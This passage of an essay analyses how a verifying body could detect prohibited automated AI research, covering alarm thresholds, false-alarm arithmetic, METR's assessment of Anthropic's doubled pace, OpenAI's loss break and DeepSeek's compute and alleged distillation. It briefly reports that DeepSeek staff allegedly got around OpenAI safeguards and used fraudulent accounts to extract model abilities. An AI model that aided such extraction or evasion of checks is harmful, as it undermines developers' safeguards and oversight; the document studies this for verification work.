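The difference is even larger when measured in prohibited research. Under the square-root formula, a fivefold pace requires 81 times the research labour, compared with nine times for a doubling. With Redwood Research's figures, a fivefold pace requires about 34 times the labour. If labour and experiments are strong complements (σ = 0.5), automation alone would never reach either trigger.

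In return, the fivefold rule would produce very few false alarms. In the invented example, a compliant party would trigger one after three months only if its measured slope exceeded its true slope by more than five standard deviations. The rule would therefore suit a verifying body that wanted to act quickly on an extreme acceleration and was willing to miss all smaller ones.

Anthropic's doubling is more sensitive but harder for an outside body to apply. Waiting a full year to measure it gives a violator time to build several models. The policy also lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects, but an outside body usually lacks the internal information to forecast one. The requirement about automation would miss a violator that could plausibly credit its progress to new chips or extra staff. Comparing progress with the fastest earlier pace would also favour a party with one unusually fast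 period in its record.

Even close observers can find this threshold hard to judge. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 after readers asked for clarification, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

Anterola and colleagues point out that their rule detects a change late, because a new model's score reflects research done before the model existed. By the time the score sets off the alarm, the party may already be using the model to speed up its research. Release dates can also mislead, since a company could delay a model to stay under the limit. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits in that case.

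### How likely a violation is after an alarm

How much an alarm should raise suspicion of a violation depends on how often violators set it off, how often compliant parties do, and how common violations are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of parties violate an agreement in a given year, and that the alarm goes off for 60% of violators and 10% of compliant parties. Among 1,000 parties, 30 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 compliant parties would set off the alarm. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, would come from violators.

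The chance of a violation has risen almost fivefold, but the party is still three times as likely to be compliant as not. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are so many more compliant parties to produce them. Other starting estimates give very different results:

| Chance of violation beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 24% | 2% |
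| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

Two governments could accept the same measurements and error rates and still draw opposite conclusions from an alarm, because they started with different estimates of the chance that the party was cheating. A government that trusts the party and starts at 1% would consider the alarm almost certainly false, while a rival that starts at 50% would be nearly certain of a violation. Even after a year without alarms, the rival would put the chance of cheating at nearly one in three.

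The error rates in this example are better than those in the simulations. Ho and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 38%, and at that rate an alarm would raise a 5% estimate to only 12%, even if the detector caught every violator. The 60% detection rate also assumes a fairly large violation. A party that secretly doubled its research labour would raise its overall pace only about 1.2 times. After six months, the 1.5× rule from the earlier table would catch it 22% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 9%, and an alarm would raise a 5% estimate to 11%.

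Two alarms from the same index are not independent, because one lucky discovery or one badly calibrated benchmark can cause both. If their errors were independent, the second alarm would raise the estimate from 24% to 65% at the original error rates. A different kind of measurement, such as pretraining loss on a secret text, would add more evidence than a second alarm from the same index, though a real discovery by a compliant party's staff could lower that loss too.

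The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of parties monitored. If a verifying body monitored ten compliant parties, each with a 10% annual false-alarm rate, and their errors were independent, it would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. It would therefore need a routine way to investigate alarms without treating each one as an accusation.

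## Attributing a faster pace to AI: the METR assessment of Anthropic

After an alarm, a verifying body knows at most that a party has sped up, and still has to find out why. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to answer that question. It examined whether AI had caused Anthropic's models to start improving faster. Anthropic's research was lawful, and the company gave METR access voluntarily, which is more cooperation than a treaty monitor could count on.

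### Eleven weeks inside the company

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

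Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the arrangement "employee-like access". The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the access included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company, and forecasts for a future model.

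*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of their scores. This is reasonable when the company wants an accurate answer, but a verifying body that suspected a party of cheating would need to run at least some of the tests itself.

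METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much faster

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index, AECI, since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, so Anthropic had made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis:

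| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the error in each model's score and, as Brinsa explains, leaves out the choice of which models to include in the fit. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Stretching the upper part of the scale, where only the newest models score well, makes recent gains look larger, and compressing it makes them look smaller. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. Based on the scores alone, Anthropic may have nearly tripled its pace or hardly sped up.

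METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

The shape of the change is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suggested that progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR's evidence, which includes scores for unreleased models, counts against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by moderate acceleration fits quite well. The difference matters for verification because a party can produce a one-time jump by training a bigger model, while a steeper slope needs a lasting cause.

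Most of the METR team concluded from the index and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It is uncertain how far the speedup extends to open-ended work.

### Weighing the causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its most valuable finding, because extra compute is the simplest alternative explanation and Anthropic's own records can show whether it is correct.

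However, the finding does not cover every use of chips, so Tadepalli could still be right that Anthropic's researchers probably also received more compute for experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Moving chips from safety research to capabilities research would speed up progress without any help from AI, though the effect is probably small. If capabilities experiments had been using 80% of research compute and then took over the rest, their compute would rise 1.25-fold, and the overall pace would rise by only about 6% under the square-root formula.

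Hiring is another possible explanation, and one researcher at Anthropic told METR it was probably the biggest factor. But hiring alone seems unlikely to be enough. Under the same formula, doubling the pace with experiment compute held fixed takes nine times the labour, so Anthropic would have needed about nine times the staff it would otherwise have had. Hiring combined with more experiments could do more, but the company would still have had to grow much faster than it had before.

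An unusually slow period before late 2025 would make the later change look larger than it was. dprkay gives the new trend as 29 index points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 and it had temporarily fallen behind, the acceleration is a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.9. Later measurements cannot correct this, because the doubt is about which past period to use as the baseline.

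METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, a subjective guess that it calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, takes METR to mean that a mix of causes started the acceleration and that AI is now the main reason it continues.

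Some of the public evidence for AI's role comes from the interviews. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

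The 80% needs some arithmetic before anyone can compare it with a threshold. It is a share of the acceleration, the extra progress on top of the old pace. Let R be the new pace as a multiple of the old one and s be AI's share of the increase. Without AI, the pace would now be 1 + (1 − s)(R − 1), so:

speed-up due to AI = R / (1 + (1 − s)(R − 1))

If R is 2 and s is 80%, then without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore makes the current pace 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times what it would otherwise be. The table gives the same calculation for METR's other estimates, with a lower and a higher share for comparison.

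| Measured acceleration (R) | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The size of the acceleration and its cause are both uncertain, and these uncertainties compound. AI may have made hardly any difference to Anthropic's pace, or it may have more than doubled it.

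METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. Most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI therefore seems to come from AI helping people. This is a further difficulty for a ban on automated research, because a rule that permitted such help would let a party double its pace in much the same way.

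### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say where it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing the present pace to AI.

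Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were also commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

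The reason is self-interested, but it would also apply under an agreement. If an inspector published the methods behind one party's algorithmic progress, the other parties could adopt them, and the agreement would speed up the research it was meant to slow. The inspector would therefore have to keep much of the evidence confidential and ask rival governments to accept its verdict.

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not also have to trust them on difficult scientific judgements. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra accepted that some redactions are unavoidable. Still, the share of a doubled pace that is due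 to AI is one of these difficult judgements, and the public cannot check it.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part, and wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. METR describes the redacted evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Publication would let others test METR's judgement, but they might still disagree.

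### Was it reinforcement learning arriving late?

The main objection to METR's attribution appeared in November 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page by a pseudonymous blogger. It starts from 2024, when the industry's frontier on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to advance about twice as fast. Examining each developer separately, nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI alone, which had begun to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and this acceleration is visible in the public index without any internal data.

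Each company therefore sped up once. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's later speedup, nostalgebraist would expect an explanation for why it looks so much like OpenAI's, which nobody attributed to coding agents because they were not yet good enough. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. If so, a verifying body that attributed Anthropic's faster pace to automated AI research would have mistaken the late adoption of a known method for prohibited automation.

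METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow any faster. METR's view of late 2025 is also compatible with the objection, since METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a great deal then. Davidson agrees that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, without any increase in research effort, though he considers this a small part if AI's contribution to research labour explains most of the acceleration.

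The parallel with 2024 is inexact. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the earlier break was April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common, although its analysis of METR's time horizons put the change in October. Anthropic was also already improving its models after pretraining. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at almost the same pretraining loss. The models were released about eight months apart, so Anthropic was gaining around 15 points a year on its old trend, mostly from the later stages of training. For reinforcement learning to explain the later break, it would have had to become much more productive at Anthropic in late 2025, not just begin then.

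OpenAI's record since then provides a better test. If researchers at both companies had comparable AI tools, and those tools caused Anthropic's break, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. On nostalgebraist's account of the index, it has not. But Cotra and Denain calculated, from a small sample of code, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. This cannot be a late gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. It doesn't show that AI caused the faster fall, but it weakens the claim that each company has had only one acceleration.

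The objection probably explains part of how Anthropic's faster pace began. METR's claim about October 2026 is harder to judge, because the two explanations differ mainly in what they imply will happen next. A new training method should give smaller returns once a company has scaled it up, while AI assistance should grow as the models improve. Separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, which METR has seen but the public has not, would help tell the two explanations apart sooner.

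### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The February report had cited a survey of model use, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

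In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

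METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already met it.

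Whether METR's estimates amount to a doubling depends on the baseline. Cotra requires that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, and METR's central estimates roughly satisfy both conditions. The July 2026 policy, however, also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. If that means the pace the company could manage today without AI, METR's central estimates imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

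The policy's other comparison, with the fastest earlier rate that lasted three model generations, is also stricter than METR's comparison with the average over 19 months, because the fastest sustained stretch was probably quicker than the average. But the policy also applies when Anthropic only expects a doubling, which makes its threshold easier to meet. METR's "plausible" therefore seems to describe the evidence more fairly than a firm yes or no.

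The August report shows a weakness in relying on declarations for verification. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, and nobody has shown it to be false. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about the estimate. A party required to declare whether it was above or below a limit could honestly leave out the same information, so the verifying body should ask for the estimate, its range and the data behind it.

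### OpenAI's study of its own research

In September, OpenAI gave what Fortune (2026) described as an unusually granular picture of its automation of AI research. On November 18 it published a further study of research acceleration that separates inputs, process and outputs. In these terms, the AI that researchers use is an input, the code they write and the experiments they run are part of the process, and better models are the output. The distinction is useful for attribution because a capability trajectory measures only the output.

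Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the study should reduce confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has risen by about 900% since July, and the rise in lines of code per contributor would, read naively, suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. Yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so if AI were nearly doubling Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should also see a very significant gain, unless the two companies were automating research in very different ways.

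The flat line for experiments suggests that more code has not led to proportionally more experiments. If experiments are hard to replace, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that would keep the gain in model quality small. But the flat line does not show that research has failed to speed up. Experiments need chips, so their number can level off when chips run short, however much code AI writes. Researchers may still choose better experiments or stop bad ones sooner, and the count treats a trivial test and a large training run alike.

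Much of the rise in AI use has come since July, and models that OpenAI trained before then cannot reflect it. This makes the comparison with METR's assessment only partly fair, because METR measured Anthropic's models over a full year, while the steepest increase in OpenAI's inputs covers four months.

The study does show how watching only one stage could mislead a monitor, who might think that OpenAI's research had been transformed if they looked only at token use, but that little had changed if they looked only at the number of experiments. Token use comes closest to measuring the conduct that a ban on automation would prohibit, though a party can also use many tokens on permitted work.

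### What a monitor with less access could establish

Someone with only public information could have found the break in Anthropic's trend, because it shows in the ordinary Epoch index. They could not have ruled out faster growth in training compute; METR needed the company's records to do that. Explaining the break would have been harder still, since empirical information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, as Toner and colleagues point out.

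Informed expectations would not have supplied the missing information. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a figure of 1.5 or more. A verifying body that started from the lower figures would have treated a measured doubling as a probable error or looked for a cause other than AI.

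A party suspected of breaking a ban would also be a much worse source of evidence than Anthropic. Anthropic's staff had no violation to hide when they told METR how AI had changed their work. Under a ban, the same answers could reveal a violation, and managers would have good reason to stop anyone from polling staff about how much faster AI made them. Some of METR's most useful evidence would then be unavailable.

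In other respects, a treaty could give inspectors more access than METR had. It could entitle them to test unreleased models and prevent a party from declining requests or dropping a planned check of its compute. With reliable records of compute and staff, inspectors could probably repeat METR's strongest step, showing that declared training compute did not explain a faster pace.

Inspectors would then face the same question as METR, which had eleven weeks of access and a willing company but could answer only with a guess of about 80%. More index scores would help them measure the acceleration better, but not identify its cause. For that, they would need records of what the party's AI systems had been doing.

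## Other causes of a sudden gain: delayed research, extra compute and copying

A verifying body that lacks such records can attribute a gain to automated research only by ruling out every other explanation. Two surprises show how hard this is, although no agreement applied to either. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining loss had suddenly begun to fall much faster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that seemed too good for the chips it said it had used. Both cases have ordinary explanations, which public information can only partly distinguish.

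### The break in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against release date and fitted two lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until about February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

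Under scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute reduces a model's loss by less each year. In the equation that Ho and colleagues adapted, extra compute shrinks only the part of the loss above an unavoidable minimum. If this part is 0.5 and a normal year's growth in effective compute cuts it by a fifth, the loss falls by 0.10 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.064 in the third. A curve that steepens instead of flattening therefore means that effective compute has started to grow faster.

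How much faster effective compute must have grown depends on its earlier growth rate. Over a small range, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been tripling each year, a fall seven times as steep would require growth of 3⁷, or about 2,200-fold a year, which is hardly believable. If it had been growing by only 50% a year because the company was concentrating on other things, the same change would require growth of 1.5⁷, or about 17-fold a year, which a much larger training run and a good set of new methods could provide.

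Part of the break may come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's sample in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on this objection from 19 reasoning models with public weights. Ivanov measured their base models' loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and the main result hardly depended on which type of data was used. But each type was a mixture of three datasets, and results from single datasets agreed less well. OpenAI used one small dataset from one source, so Ord's objection still has some force.

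### Two years of research at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could use all of this within a few months. gw cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph.

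The timing also leaves room for a series of larger training runs, some of which may have overlapped. gw infers that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw does not claim that such a series took place, but calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

Simple arithmetic shows whether a backlog could be large enough. Let r be the yearly fall in loss that OpenAI would have recorded without the delay. For two years it recorded only 0.022 a year, which leaves a backlog of 2 × (r − 0.022). In the nine months to November 2026 METR's line falls by 0.117, and this has to cover both the backlog and nine months of ordinary progress:

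0.117 = 2 × (r − 0.022) + 0.75 × r

The solution is about 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the rate that OpenAI recorded before the break but less than the fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. A two-year backlog could therefore account for the whole break. Once the backlog ran out, the loss should go back to falling by about 0.06 a year, whereas help from AI should increase as the models improve. If the loss were still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, research from 2024 would be a poor explanation.

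Unused compute can also cause a sudden gain. A company that triples its compute every year, but uses the same amount to train each base model for two years, can then train one with nine times as much. In the year of the jump, the company's declared total would triple as usual.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This is what we would expect if OpenAI had neglected pretraining and had more to catch up on. But Anthropic had no comparable stall, so its faster fall suggests that something else, such as better chips or AI assistance, helped both companies.

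OpenAI's expectations also lend gw some support. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. If AI had already caused most of the 2026 break, it would be odd to expect the avalanche later. AI may still have helped people work through the backlog, but the loss figures cannot show how much.

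### Why the capability indexes show no break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index (MCI) has a matching bend in early 2026. This is puzzling because a model that predicts text much better should usually score better on other tests too.

In a research note on December 5, 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a possible explanation for why the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 2023 to 2025 while their pretraining loss barely moved. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The three researchers think that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. Pretraining loss measures only the first skill, but the indexes also reward the second because they let a model write at length before it answers. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's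 models, and better long reasoning would explain the higher scores.

For the index to stay straight in 2026, the gains from long reasoning must have slowed at about the time when pretraining sped up. How much they had to slow depends on how much pretraining had contributed earlier. Let x be the share of OpenAI's index gains that came from falling loss before the break, and m the later pace of all other gains, as a multiple of their old pace. If each unit of loss keeps its value, the total pace is unchanged when:

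7.1 × x + m × (1 − x) = 1

The other gains must have slowed by about a third if x is 5%, and by about two-thirds if x is 10%. If x were more than 14%, no slowdown could offset the faster fall in loss. METR's explanation therefore works best if pretraining contributed very little at OpenAI before 2026.

Some slowdown is plausible. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes a very high share of training compute, and that share perhaps cannot double again. dprkay also suggests that indexes may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. A verifying body could test METR's explanation by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, a break should then appear in the scores.

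In Ivanov's data on open-weight models, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0) when the base model's loss stayed the same. The frontier of these models rose by 13.3 points a year in total, so only about half of the progress came with lower loss. Ivanov does not know whether this is also true of the leading closed models. If it is, a monitor who watches only the index or only the loss can miss about half of the progress, and a break in one does not prove a break in the other.

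### DeepSeek and the compute it declared

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of the whole project. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

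A monitor applying this inference to DeepSeek-V3 would have found a large unexplained gain. V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, on most benchmarks. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 11.5 times as much. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2.7 a year. That rate accounts for a factor of 1.5 over five months and leaves a factor of 7.6 unexplained.

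Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the result was nevertheless close to the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was weaker than the best American models of the previous year by a factor of two in compute. Together, these estimates meant that it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models. Eight times V3's declared cost of $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the few tens of millions of dollars spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But he accepted DeepSeek's declared cost and still found no anomaly. Much of the 7.6-fold gain came from comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which was inefficient for its time.

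#### Did DeepSeek use undeclared chips?

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types from the H100's generation, including some that Nvidia could legally sell in China. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around the export rules. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

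DeepSeek certainly had more than 2,048 chips. In 2024 it had described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older chip, and in September 2025 it acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments on R1. But the declaration covered one training run, so it is compatible with a larger stock. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, that run used 4% of them.

Anyone can partly check the declared run, because DeepSeek published the model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. An H800 can do nearly 1,000 trillion at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the declared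 hours are realistic. However, this check relies on DeepSeek's own token count. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens, the run would have taken twice the compute, and the published model would look the same from outside.

#### Did it copy American models?

Shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by a US House committee, said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The report quoted OpenAI's finding that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Neither OpenAI nor the committee published the logs that would let outsiders check this.

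During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text. DeepSeek also reported in the paper that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature* that other groups' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without copying. Such attempts can show that distillation was unnecessary, but they cannot rule out that DeepSeek used it.

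In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities, and attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. That is tiny compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, but it is about a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training. The accusation makes the earlier suspicion more credible, but it concerns later conduct and does not establish how DeepSeek made V3 or R1.

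Known methods explain a good part of V3's efficiency. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to a debate about algorithmic progress, lists techniques that DeepSeek described in public. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 8 of its 256 small experts, plus one shared expert, for each token. It also compresses the data it must keep in memory and learns to predict several tokens at once. Rivals could read about these techniques and try them, but they could not examine a secret stock of chips in the same way. DeepSeek probably had more chips than the public first assumed and may have copied some answers, but its result does not require either.

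### How much copying can add

DeepSeek's experiments show why distillation is a serious confounder. The company improved a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family in two separate ways. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition. After distillation, in which it trained on examples written by a teacher model, R1, it solved 72.6%. Distillation also took far less compute, because most of the compute had already gone into the teacher. A verifying body that knew the student model's declared compute but didn't know about the teacher would see a gain that the student's developer could not have achieved with its own research.

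A student model normally stays near or below its teacher in the skills it copies. Distillation can therefore explain how a party catches up, but it doesn't explain well how one overtakes everyone else. A developer that copies its own best model is an exception. dprkay suggests that Anthropic's Opus models improved by 34.8 index points a year partly because the company could distil from the larger Mythos family, which was improving by 27 to 29 points a year. The two trend lines would soon cross if both continued, so either the Opus trend has to flatten or the Mythos trend has to steepen. dprkay thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because the newest Opus models are already close to the Mythos line.

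### Data and reinforcement learning

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better training methods. They trained models with every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient (about 51% a year), and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient (about 24% a year). The two gains were mostly independent.

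Better data may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones can take in almost any text, and that the main value of better recipes may have been to make very large runs possible at all. A verifying body could still use their design to estimate how much of a party's gain came from data, by retraining last year's method on this year's data at small scale. This would not show whether people or automated researchers improved the data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks much of the work of improving data consists of trying different datasets and seeing what happens, which automated researchers could do.

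Reinforcement learning is easier to detect because it raises scores without lowering the base model's loss, as in Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. If nostalgebraist is right, it also explains Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025. A burst of progress from scaling up reinforcement learning should fade. A developer that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can raise the share to 50%, a 50-fold increase, without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth in reinforcement learning compute requires more total training compute.

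### Separating the causes

Several causes can act together, and each may be too small to notice. Three doublings, from better data, a published method and distillation, multiply to an eightfold gain, which is more than the 7.6-fold gain that seemed unexplained in DeepSeek's case. A verifying body that rejected each cause because that cause alone could not explain the whole gain would wrongly conclude that something prohibited had happened. It has to estimate the causes jointly and account for their combined effect.

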